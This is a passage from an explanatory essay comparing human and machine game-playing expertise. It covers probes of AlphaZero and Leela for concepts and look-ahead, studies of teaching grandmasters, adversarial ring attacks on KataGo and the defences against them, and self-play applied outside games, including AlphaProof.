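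Researchers usually report a probe's result as $r^2$. Suppose four test positions have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe estimates 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Always guessing the average score, 2.5, would give squared errors that add up to 5, so $r^2$ is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A perfect probe has an $r^2$ of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an $r^2$ of 0.

The probe has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute king safety from the arrangement of the pieces. Even a simple probe may detect a concept that the network never uses. It may also detect something that only correlates with king safety, such as the number of pawns near the king. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to alter the network's activations and see whether its choice of move changes.

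McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's network for chess concepts using positions from 100,000 human games, none of which it had trained on. They took many of the concepts from the formulas that an older version of Stockfish used to score positions, and wrote 116 more. After AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score from the middle layers with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Probes could also tell whether a player was able to capture the queen or threatened checkmate. They did worse on some facts about pawns, but each probe could use only a small part of the activations, which may have been too little for pieces scattered across the board.

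In all twelve positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for such captures, because its search plays exchanges out before scoring the position. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. Some of the difference between the two programs' knowledge therefore comes from the search each was built around.

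### Material first, king safety later

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on versions of the network saved during a million steps of training. They also checked how well human concepts predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to help predict that estimate after about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces followed from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the network's implicit piece values were close to those in chess textbooks. Probes on a second training run, which started from different random parameters, showed concepts developing in much the same way.

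Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, compared games between successive versions before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it judged material better, and the version at 64,000 steps won because it understood king safety. By 128,000 steps, the program was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first. This shared order may come from the game, since an extra queen helps even a player who moves almost at random, while a safe king matters only against opponents who know how to attack. The evidence is still correlational, because it shows only that human concepts predict the network's numbers.

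Kramnik also noticed that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before long-term strategy. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this happened because better knowledge lets the same amount of search reach further. If 20 moves look plausible at every turn, there are 400 possible lines two moves long and 8,000 lines three moves long, so the 800 simulations that AlphaZero runs in training can't cover every three-move line. If only three moves look plausible, there are 729 lines six moves long, and 800 simulations can cover them all.

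### Openings in two histories

The variety of opening moves changed in opposite directions for AlphaZero and human players. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves in bits. Raising 2 to the number of bits gives the equivalent number of equally popular moves.

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human games | 1.3 moves (1400–1800) | 3.7 moves (end of the twentieth century) |
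| AlphaZero's network | 20 moves (untrained) | 6.8 to 8.1 moves (after a million steps) |

Most early human players opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and alternatives became popular only over centuries. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 legal first moves about the same probability, then dropped most of the bad ones, mostly between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. Both changes partly reflect the starting points, since people learned from and copied earlier players, while AlphaZero's network started with random parameters. The final figures also aren't directly comparable, because AlphaZero trained on games with added noise, which keeps some probability on every move.

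AlphaZero's openings also depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight, Black can advance a pawn to challenge the bishop or reply with the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random parameters. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. Human experts long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik made it fashionable. The two replies are about equally good, so the same learner in the same environment can adopt either.

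### Looking ahead inside the network

AlphaZero's search looks ahead because its designers programmed it to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a chess network can also learn to look ahead. With the search switched off, they studied a version of Leela's network, a transformer with 109 million parameters trained on the searches of an earlier Leela. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

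In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who foresees the checkmate has a reason to make the knight move. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should therefore affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the rook won't reach h4 until White's next turn.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. They made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for instance with one piece removed, such that the change affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. They ran the original puzzle through Leela and replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered copy. Then they measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell, where the log odds of a move with probability $p$ are

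$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Replacing one middle layer's activations on the square of White's second move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of White's first move and the one the researchers had altered, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

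Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information travels through the network. Transformers pass information between positions through attention heads. In one head, they set to zero the single number that controls the flow from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this change alone cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could also predict White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Unlike the probes on AlphaZero, the interventions on this network show that it used the information about future moves.

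If Halina is right that AlphaGo's tree search does part of what psychologists call insight, a network can also do some of that work without anyone programming it to. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, keeping only the 22,500 out of 900,000 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. Sacrifices were common in these puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the opponent didn't recapture on the square of the first move. The network may rely on simpler rules of thumb in most ordinary positions.

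### How far the look-ahead goes

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer puzzles and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh if the opponent's replies are counted, as chess programmers do). The player's fourth move was close to the limit, since a probe could predict its square only slightly better than chance. Cruz also studied positions with two good continuations. Disrupting the later part of one often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it were comparing the two.

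Probes could find the opponent's replies in the network, but neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found much effect from changing the activations for a reply's square when that square differed from the squares of the player's own moves. A person calculating a line of play has to consider what the opponent will do. The replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to matter much, or the network may represent them in a more scattered way. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

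The network's design also shapes how it compares moves. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke Leela's computation into simpler parts and found that it considers possibilities in parallel. They connect this with the structure of the network's output, which scores every move at once. People can't consider possibilities in parallel when they calculate consciously, so Leela and human players do seem to differ in mechanism here.

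A network can also find the right move internally and then choose another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same Leela network would play if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the solution but the final layer chose a different move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network switched to a quiet move in about two-thirds of them. The evidence of look-ahead was nearly as strong in these puzzles as in the ones the network solved.

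Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers bias the network towards safe moves. When they adjusted the activations so that the network put less weight on defending against threats, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The bias probably came from the network's training games, where such sacrifices are rare. AlphaZero-style search would have corrected the mistake, because it gave the right move an average of 93% of its visits in these positions.

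### What masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began the modern study of human chess skill by asking players to think aloud while they chose a move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, first published in Dutch in 1946, he reported that grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs without looking noticeably further ahead or considering many more moves. The grandmasters tended to notice the good moves early. Players also followed one line of play at a time and often returned to it to look deeper, unlike a network that scores every move at once.

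Grandmasters could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested this ability in a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a position from the middle of a real game, the master put about 16 pieces in the right places, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost this advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and don't simply have better memories. The study had only three players, and later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions, but the main result has held up well.

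AlphaZero receives the whole position as input, so it doesn't have to remember the board. But its network, like a master's chunks (familiar patterns of pieces), draws on experience of many earlier positions to suggest promising moves immediately. Both depend on new positions resembling earlier ones.

### Planning in a simpler game

Psychologists still disagree about whether experts plan further ahead than novices. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, describes the debate as being over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Planning depth is hard to measure in chess because the game is so complicated, while most laboratory tasks are too simple for anyone to plan very far ahead.

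van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a game of medium difficulty, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares and try to get four in a row. They also built a computer model of how people play. The model scores a position by its patterns, such as three in a row with a free fourth square, and looks further along the lines that seem best. It sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. Adjusting the model to fit a player's moves gives an estimate of how far ahead that player looks.

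Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found, in the final version of *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, that stronger players planned further ahead, whether they played in the laboratory or on their phones. Stronger players also remembered and reconstructed board patterns more accurately. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers concluded that people plan better when they recognise patterns faster and more accurately, and that even modest practice can help them plan further ahead.

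Knowledge and depth are similarly connected in AlphaZero, whose search reaches further as its network learns which moves to ignore. The model of human players also broadly resembles AlphaZero, because both judge positions and search selectively. But van Opheusden and colleagues built search into their model, so a good fit to people's moves is only limited evidence that people search this way. They strengthened the case by using the model to predict how long people took over a move and where they looked.

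### Positions examined per move

Researchers have counted positions in different ways, so the comparison between people and programs is rough.

| Player | Positions per move |
|---|---|
| Leela's network without search | 1 |
| De Groot's players, thinking aloud | Rarely more than about 100 |
| Human grandmaster, DeepMind's estimate | Hundreds |
| AlphaZero in training | 800 simulations |
| AlphaZero in a match, one minute | 3.6 million |
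| Stockfish in the same match, one minute | 3.6 billion |

The figures in the last two rows are the speeds DeepMind measured, multiplied by 60 seconds. They are much higher than DeepMind's own round estimates for AlphaZero and conventional engines. De Groot's count is probably too low, because people don't mention everything they notice.

Given a full minute, AlphaZero examines thousands of times as many positions as a person, and McGrath and colleagues agree that programs of this kind still search far more than people do. But superhuman play doesn't always require so much search. KataGo is already well above the best human Go players with 512 simulations per move, which is in the range of DeepMind's estimate of how many positions a grandmaster examines. Jenner and colleagues rate Leela's network above 2600 on Lichess when it examines only the current position. Sandmann and colleagues, who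 partly randomised its first five moves, measured it at 2099 to 2306, which is still far above the site's average.

These networks therefore get more information from each position than a person does, and they also examine more positions in matches. But a single pass through a network with 109 million parameters isn't equivalent to one human thought, so we can't tell from the number of positions examined whether either searches more efficiently.

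### Extracting ideas that human games lack

AlphaZero's network might also contain concepts that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find some and teach them to grandmasters. They couldn't use ordinary probes, which need a person to define the concept in advance, so they worked as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training.
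2. They ran AlphaZero's search in these positions and compared the line of play it chose with lines it rejected. Then they looked for a set of weights, like a probe's, that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step, or a lower one if the plan was to avoid something. They treated each set as a candidate concept and preferred sets that used few activations.
3. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in a concept's positions, trained it on examples and tested it on new ones. They compared this with training on random positions, to make sure that the concept itself helped. Requiring concepts to be teachable in this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.
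4. They checked whether they could rebuild the concept more accurately from the network's activations in AlphaZero's games than from its activations in human games. This removed another 27.1% of what remained.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidate concepts were kept. Schut and colleagues tested whether the method finds concepts that AlphaZero's network uses by applying it to known chess themes and strengthening the resulting patterns in the network's activations. The network then solved more puzzles on those themes.

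Passing the novelty test doesn't prove that a concept is new to human players. Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network, so a concept could pass because it fits AlphaZero's games better, even if some grandmasters already understood it. The two sets also overlapped heavily. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games produced only about 5% more independent patterns of activation than positions from human games.

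### Four grandmasters and 52 puzzles

Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

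In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop one square further, drew a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could sacrifice the queen in one of the lines that followed. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea "clever".

Schut and colleagues report percentages, from which the number of correct answers follows.

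| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, and one player solved just one more. If studying the solutions made no difference and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved.

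Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so the gain could have other causes. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may have become used to the format, or learned that an odd-looking move was often the right answer. They may have become better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in general without learning the particular concepts. To separate these explanations, a control group of grandmasters would have to study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then take the same final test. The researchers made this sort of comparison only when they taught the concepts to a network.

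The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that people can understand AlphaZero's ideas. The players could explain many of the plans after seeing them, and sometimes described them as new or unnatural. But they didn't learn every concept. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space, then missed a similar idea in the final test. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in that test but chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest they may have done so because they were more used to other strategies.

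### Differences that training could explain

Schut and colleagues also list ways in which AlphaZero's play differs from the grandmasters', and they suggest reasons for each.

People learn general principles, such as controlling the centre and bringing the king to safety early. AlphaZero had no teacher, and it seems more willing to attack on both sides of the board or give up material for space. This difference lies in what each player learned from, and a person who had never had a chess lesson might not follow these principles either.

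AlphaZero also plays as though its opponent were as strong as it is, because it trained against a copy of itself. A person in a drawn position may choose a slightly worse move that makes it easy for the other player to make a mistake. AlphaZero never had a weaker opponent to practise this on. Maia, a chess network that learned from human games, shows how much training can change the moves a network chooses.

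AlphaZero doesn't favor quick wins, because its training rewarded every win with +1, whether the game lasted 30 moves or 130. If designers reduced the reward by 1% with each move, a win after 30 moves would be worth 0.74 and one after 130 only 0.27, so training would favor faster wins. Human players get tired and run short of time, so they often simplify a winning position to reduce the risk of a mistake.

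AlphaZero can also calculate more than human players, so it can defend complicated positions that they would avoid. This difference comes from its hardware and search, not its training conditions. The other explanations are conjectures, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, but researchers could test them by changing AlphaZero's opponents or its reward.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The four grandmasters studied a few puzzles each, but professional Go players have had years to learn from programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, 2023). They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's preferred move.

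Professional Go players made markedly better moves after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. They also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves improved. This suggests that they did more than memorise the openings that programs played most often, although some of the new moves may also have come from programs.

All professionals gained access to strong programs at about the same time, so this study has no control group either. Because a program judged the moves, the results may partly measure how closely people came to play like programs. Even so, professionals changed their play within a few years, after decades of much slower change. People had evidently been capable of better Go all along, and had been limited partly by what they could learn from.

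## Tests with unfamiliar opponents and positions

A program that learns by self-play trains only on positions that arise in games against itself or its copies. It can be superhuman in those and still make serious mistakes in positions that no sensible opponent would aim for. Researchers have found such positions in Go and chess, including some that a beginner would handle correctly. The program may lack a concept that the beginner has, which would suggest a difference in kind, or self-play may not have given it practice in these positions. Researchers have tried to provide that practice, and the results help to decide between the two explanations.

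### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to do nothing but beat KataGo. They used a method like AlphaZero's, with a few changes:

1. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves.
2. When its search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could run that network on any position, but the adversary had no access to its parameters.
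3. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to ones that searched more.

Their first adversary exploited a scoring rule by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues then blocked such passes and trained another adversary with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. With 10 million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

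The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. KataGo's results against good players are therefore weak evidence of how badly it can do against a poor one.

### Rings of stones

In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

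The same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but it had never trained against either program, and a player this weak should win no games. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy to win more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. According to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a 5-kyu player, an intermediate amateur, also reported success.

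KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, another forum post. He suspects that the network estimates a group's liberties by passing counts from stone to neighbouring stone. He thinks this rule would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a correct one. A toy version shows how a ring of stones could make the rule fail. Each stone adds its own liberties to the count it receives and passes the total on. In a line of stones with two liberties, the count is two when it reaches the end. In a ring, the count keeps circulating and adds the same liberties again, reaching four after the second lap and six after the third, so a group about to be captured looks safe. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation, though not in every detail.

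Self-play would also tend to preserve the mistake. Surrounding a ring takes many moves, and a network that evaluates the ring as safe rates those moves as wasted. When the same network plays both sides, neither side tries the attack, so the training games never show the ring being captured.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network when that network used 4,096 simulations per move. The adversary still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

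Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had been trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. They also ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary against KataGo, then trained KataGo against that adversary. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

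| Defence | Adversary's wins, 4,096 simulations | Adversary's wins, 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | – |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | – | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones they enclosed. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can stop any of these attacks almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring itself. KataGo learned to defend against each kind of ring it practised on, but then lost to a new kind.

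Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, then couldn't recapture when it needed to because the move would have repeated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. One of the network's inputs marks moves forbidden by this rule, so it had the relevant information. The adversary trained with 6% as much computing as the network and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations.

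The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary trained against the final network of the nine-round defence won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defence also made the network weaker in ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo of 2022 when each used 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues point out that defending against any one known attack takes little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might yet solve the problem. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

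*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known imperfections of programs like AlphaZero, but cites the earlier experiments. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may do better.

### Networks that learned from people

The transformer's losses led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that the weakness comes from AlphaZero-style training, or deep learning in general, rather than the convolutional design. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and tested them on 24 of the adversary's games. The attack had an estimated 70% chance of working against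 a purely convolutional network, and 24% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

So a network can also learn the mistake from human games, presumably because people seldom build such rings. The network's design matters too, since the two networks learned from the same games and one was much less vulnerable. But Ju and colleagues used recorded games, and an adversary trained against the mixed network might have done better, as the new adversaries did against KataGo's defences.

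Mistakes with ladders are harder to explain by a lack of practice, because ladders are common in Go. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the result depends on whether a stone far away blocks the path. Beginners learn to follow the diagonal with their eyes, but ELF OpenGo often misplayed ladders, and KataGo's designers wrote separate code to mark them for the network. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network recognised ladders correctly 59% of the time, and the mixed network 80%. Strong players rarely play out a ladder when they can see how it ends, so ladders may appear less in training games than one would expect, but the difference between the two networks must still come from their design.

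### Chess positions that mislead engines

Chess players have long composed positions to expose computers' weaknesses. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) collected 53 of them, including fortresses, in which the weaker side can't win but has a defence that the stronger side can't break through. In one, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, White is far behind in material but can draw by keeping the king on white squares. AlphaZero's network gave all of White's legal moves about the same probability and predicted that White would win. After searching, AlphaZero predicted that White would lose.

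AlphaZero solved about 4% of this set of puzzles, with a million simulations per position. Zahavy and colleagues used a version that trained faster but played worse than the published one. They cite an earlier report that people can solve most such puzzles. The comparison favours people, because the composers kept the positions that engines got wrong.

Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. After this training, it solved 96% of the puzzles. On a smaller set of puzzles that need several correct moves in a row, its success rate rose from 12% to 76%, and to 94% when it also practised from positions partway through the solutions and explored more. AlphaZero's procedure could therefore learn to play these positions, but ordinary self-play had not led it to them.

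What AlphaZero learned carried over to similar positions but not much further. It solved 88% of the rest of the set after practising on part of it, but only 12% when it practised on one Penrose position and faced a different one. A single position is very little to learn from, but a person who understood why the first fortress holds might well recognise the second.

Variety in self-play helped too. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of AlphaZero players that shared one network and were rewarded for placing their pieces differently from one another. The team played no more training games than ordinary AlphaZero and never started practice games from the puzzle positions, yet it solved more of the puzzles. Ordinary self-play had produced one good way to play and left others unexplored.

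### New rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) studied nine variants of chess, including one without castling, one in which pawns can also move sideways, and one in which players can capture their own pieces. They trained a new AlphaZero for each variant from random parameters, using the same settings and a million training steps each time.

In the sideways-pawn variant, the new players moved a pawn sideways in 99.6% of games, and such moves made up 11.4% of all moves. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin defence, which relies on a line where White's main reply is to castle. Players trained without castling did not have this preference. The learning procedure therefore adapts easily to new rules, provided the system can be trained again from scratch.

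These results don't show how well the player trained on ordinary chess would have played without castling. Engineers could delete castling from the rules its search uses, and it would then play legally. But its network would still evaluate positions as if the kings could castle to safety, and only the search could correct that.

People can switch to a chess variant without relearning the game from scratch. Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first no-castling match between grandmasters in December 2019, and a tournament in Chennai followed in January 2020. How much weaker the players became is unknown. Mistakes in unfamiliar positions could explain why 89% of the Chennai games had a winner, but Tomašev and colleagues found that AlphaZero also drew less often without castling. A fair comparison would have a grandmaster and an AlphaZero trained only on standard chess play the same variant,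 and measure how much worse each became.

### Missing practice or a missing concept

The chess puzzles are the best evidence that unfamiliar positions cause these failures. AlphaZero went from solving almost none of them to solving almost all of them after training with the same learning procedure from different starting positions. In Go, practice also removed each particular weakness.

But a lack of practice can't explain why people do better. Most amateurs have never seen one of these rings either, and they have played far fewer games than KataGo. They judge the position correctly because they know that a group without liberties is captured whatever its shape, and they can count liberties. KataGo's search applies the same rule exactly, but only to positions it reaches, and the network has to evaluate the positions before the capture.

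Attempts to defend KataGo support the same conclusion. If it had lacked only examples, practice on some rings should have taught it about slightly different ones. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of its training games while it was learning to defend were against the current adversary, yet each new ring still caused it trouble. KataGo generalises from these examples much less well than a person does, and this is due to how it learns as well as to its environment.

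The network still seems to have some trace of the concept. Wang and colleagues compared its activations for a ring with those for an almost identical position in which one stone broke the ring. A few activations in one layer differed sharply, and practice on ring positions had changed the same ones. Early in KataGo's defensive training, Wu, posting on the Go forum as lightvector, reported that it had improved mainly in positions close to the capture. He expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions. Once the network recognises danger two moves before a capture, the search can find it from further away, and the network can learn from the search to recognise it earlier.

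The results don't establish a difference in learning ability. KataGo improved with practice, and nobody knows how it would do after training on far more varied attacks. Amateurs also learned to count and to recognize closed loops outside Go, while KataGo has learned only from Go. Someone who thinks that only the pressures differ can attribute the amateurs' advantage to this wider training. One could test this by teaching a network to count and trace shapes in many other settings before it learns Go, then checking whether it needs fewer examples to learn to handle rings.

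### The comparison with optical illusions

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people have blind spots too. In a familiar illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Researchers usually attribute this to visual habits that work well in ordinary scenes. KataGo may misjudge rings for a similar reason, because it relies on a rule that is nearly always right.

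The comparison with an optical illusion fails after the initial mistake. Someone who suspects an illusion can measure the lines and trust the ruler, even though they still look unequal. KataGo's nearest equivalent to a ruler is its search, but the mistaken network guides which moves the search examines, so even 10 million simulations often miss the danger. A person who lost a large group this way would also be on guard in the next game. KataGo's parameters stay fixed between games, so Pelrine could beat it repeatedly with the same idea. This last difference applies to the trained player, not the learning procedure, which can correct the mistake when given the right games.

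We also can't be sure that people lack such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' adversary could practise for as long as needed against opponents that never learned from their defeats, and no one has been able to study a human player in this way. In vision, Tseng and colleagues note that it is still unclear how much the tiny image changes that fool programs also affect people.

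## Self-play outside board games

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that its method would not work for less structured problems such as understanding language or controlling robots, which have no clear objective. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was more cautious. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), he wasn't sure that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, because games are so unusual.

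Other researchers told Quanta Magazine how games differ from most real-world problems. Noam Brown, who built poker programs, said that most real-world interactions involve hidden information. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, said that all the successes had come in worlds a computer can simulate perfectly. No simulator reproduced how a bottle cap feels well enough to teach a robot to screw one on. Objectives are also hard to write down outside games. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was meant to engage people, and Domingos said that racist insults turned out to work best.

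### How the predictions turned out

Hidden information did not hold programs back for long. Brown's program Libratus had already beaten four poker professionals in January 2017. Quanta Magazine still listed the video game StarCraft II as unbeaten in 2018, but within two years AlphaStar had beaten top players at it, and OpenAI Five had beaten top players at Dota 2, another game in which players see only part of the map. *SPADE* (2026) counts both programs among the successes of self-play, although AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human games. Both games have a winner and run on a computer, so these results did not address Finn's and Domingos's doubts.

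Etzioni's prediction about language was right about the method. Machines now handle language well, but they learned it by predicting human text. Robot control is less clear, because MuZero's descendants have done well at it mainly in simulations that supply a score. DeepMind had also hoped to apply similar techniques to protein folding, but AlphaFold, its later program for predicting protein shapes, learned mainly from shapes that experimenters had already measured.

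AlphaZero's method has succeeded outside board games when researchers could turn a problem into a game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) mentions relatives of AlphaZero that found faster ways to sort lists and multiply matrices. A computer can check both kinds of answer exactly. The sceptics were therefore right about the conditions the method needs, but more problems can meet those conditions than they expected.

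### Mathematics as a game

The most ambitious conversion is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that treats theorem proving as a game. It works in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A position consists of the facts established so far and the statements still to be proved. A move is a tactic, which is a command for one step of the proof. For example, a player proving that $n(n+1)$ is always even could split the problem into the cases where $n$ is even and where $n$ is odd. Lean rejects invalid steps and accepts a proof only when nothing remains to be proved.

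Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits the problem, the score depends only on the longest branch. Suppose one split leaves branches of 3 and 7 steps, and another leaves two branches of 5. Both need 10 more steps, but the first scores −7 and the second −5, so the program learns to divide the work evenly.

A transformer with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero's then explores the suggestions. It converts the estimated number of remaining steps, $T$, into a value:

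$$Q = \gamma^{\,T-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a position one step from a proof would be worth 1, and a position ten steps away about 0.39. The search usually prefers high values, but when it has several branches to prove it turns to the hardest first, since one failed branch ruins the proof.

AlphaProof doesn't use self-play in the strict sense, because it has no opponent to make its task harder as it improves. Chess players reach every position from the same starting point, but no single starting point leads to all of mathematics, so DeepMind supplied about 80 million problem statements. A scheduler replaces the autocurriculum that an opponent would provide by favouring new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. AlphaProof tries to prove some statements and disprove others, so it can learn even from false ones.

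AlphaProof learns only from completed proofs and disproofs, whereas AlphaZero also learns from the losing side's positions. AlphaProof's training is closer to selection, because only successful behaviour shapes the next version.

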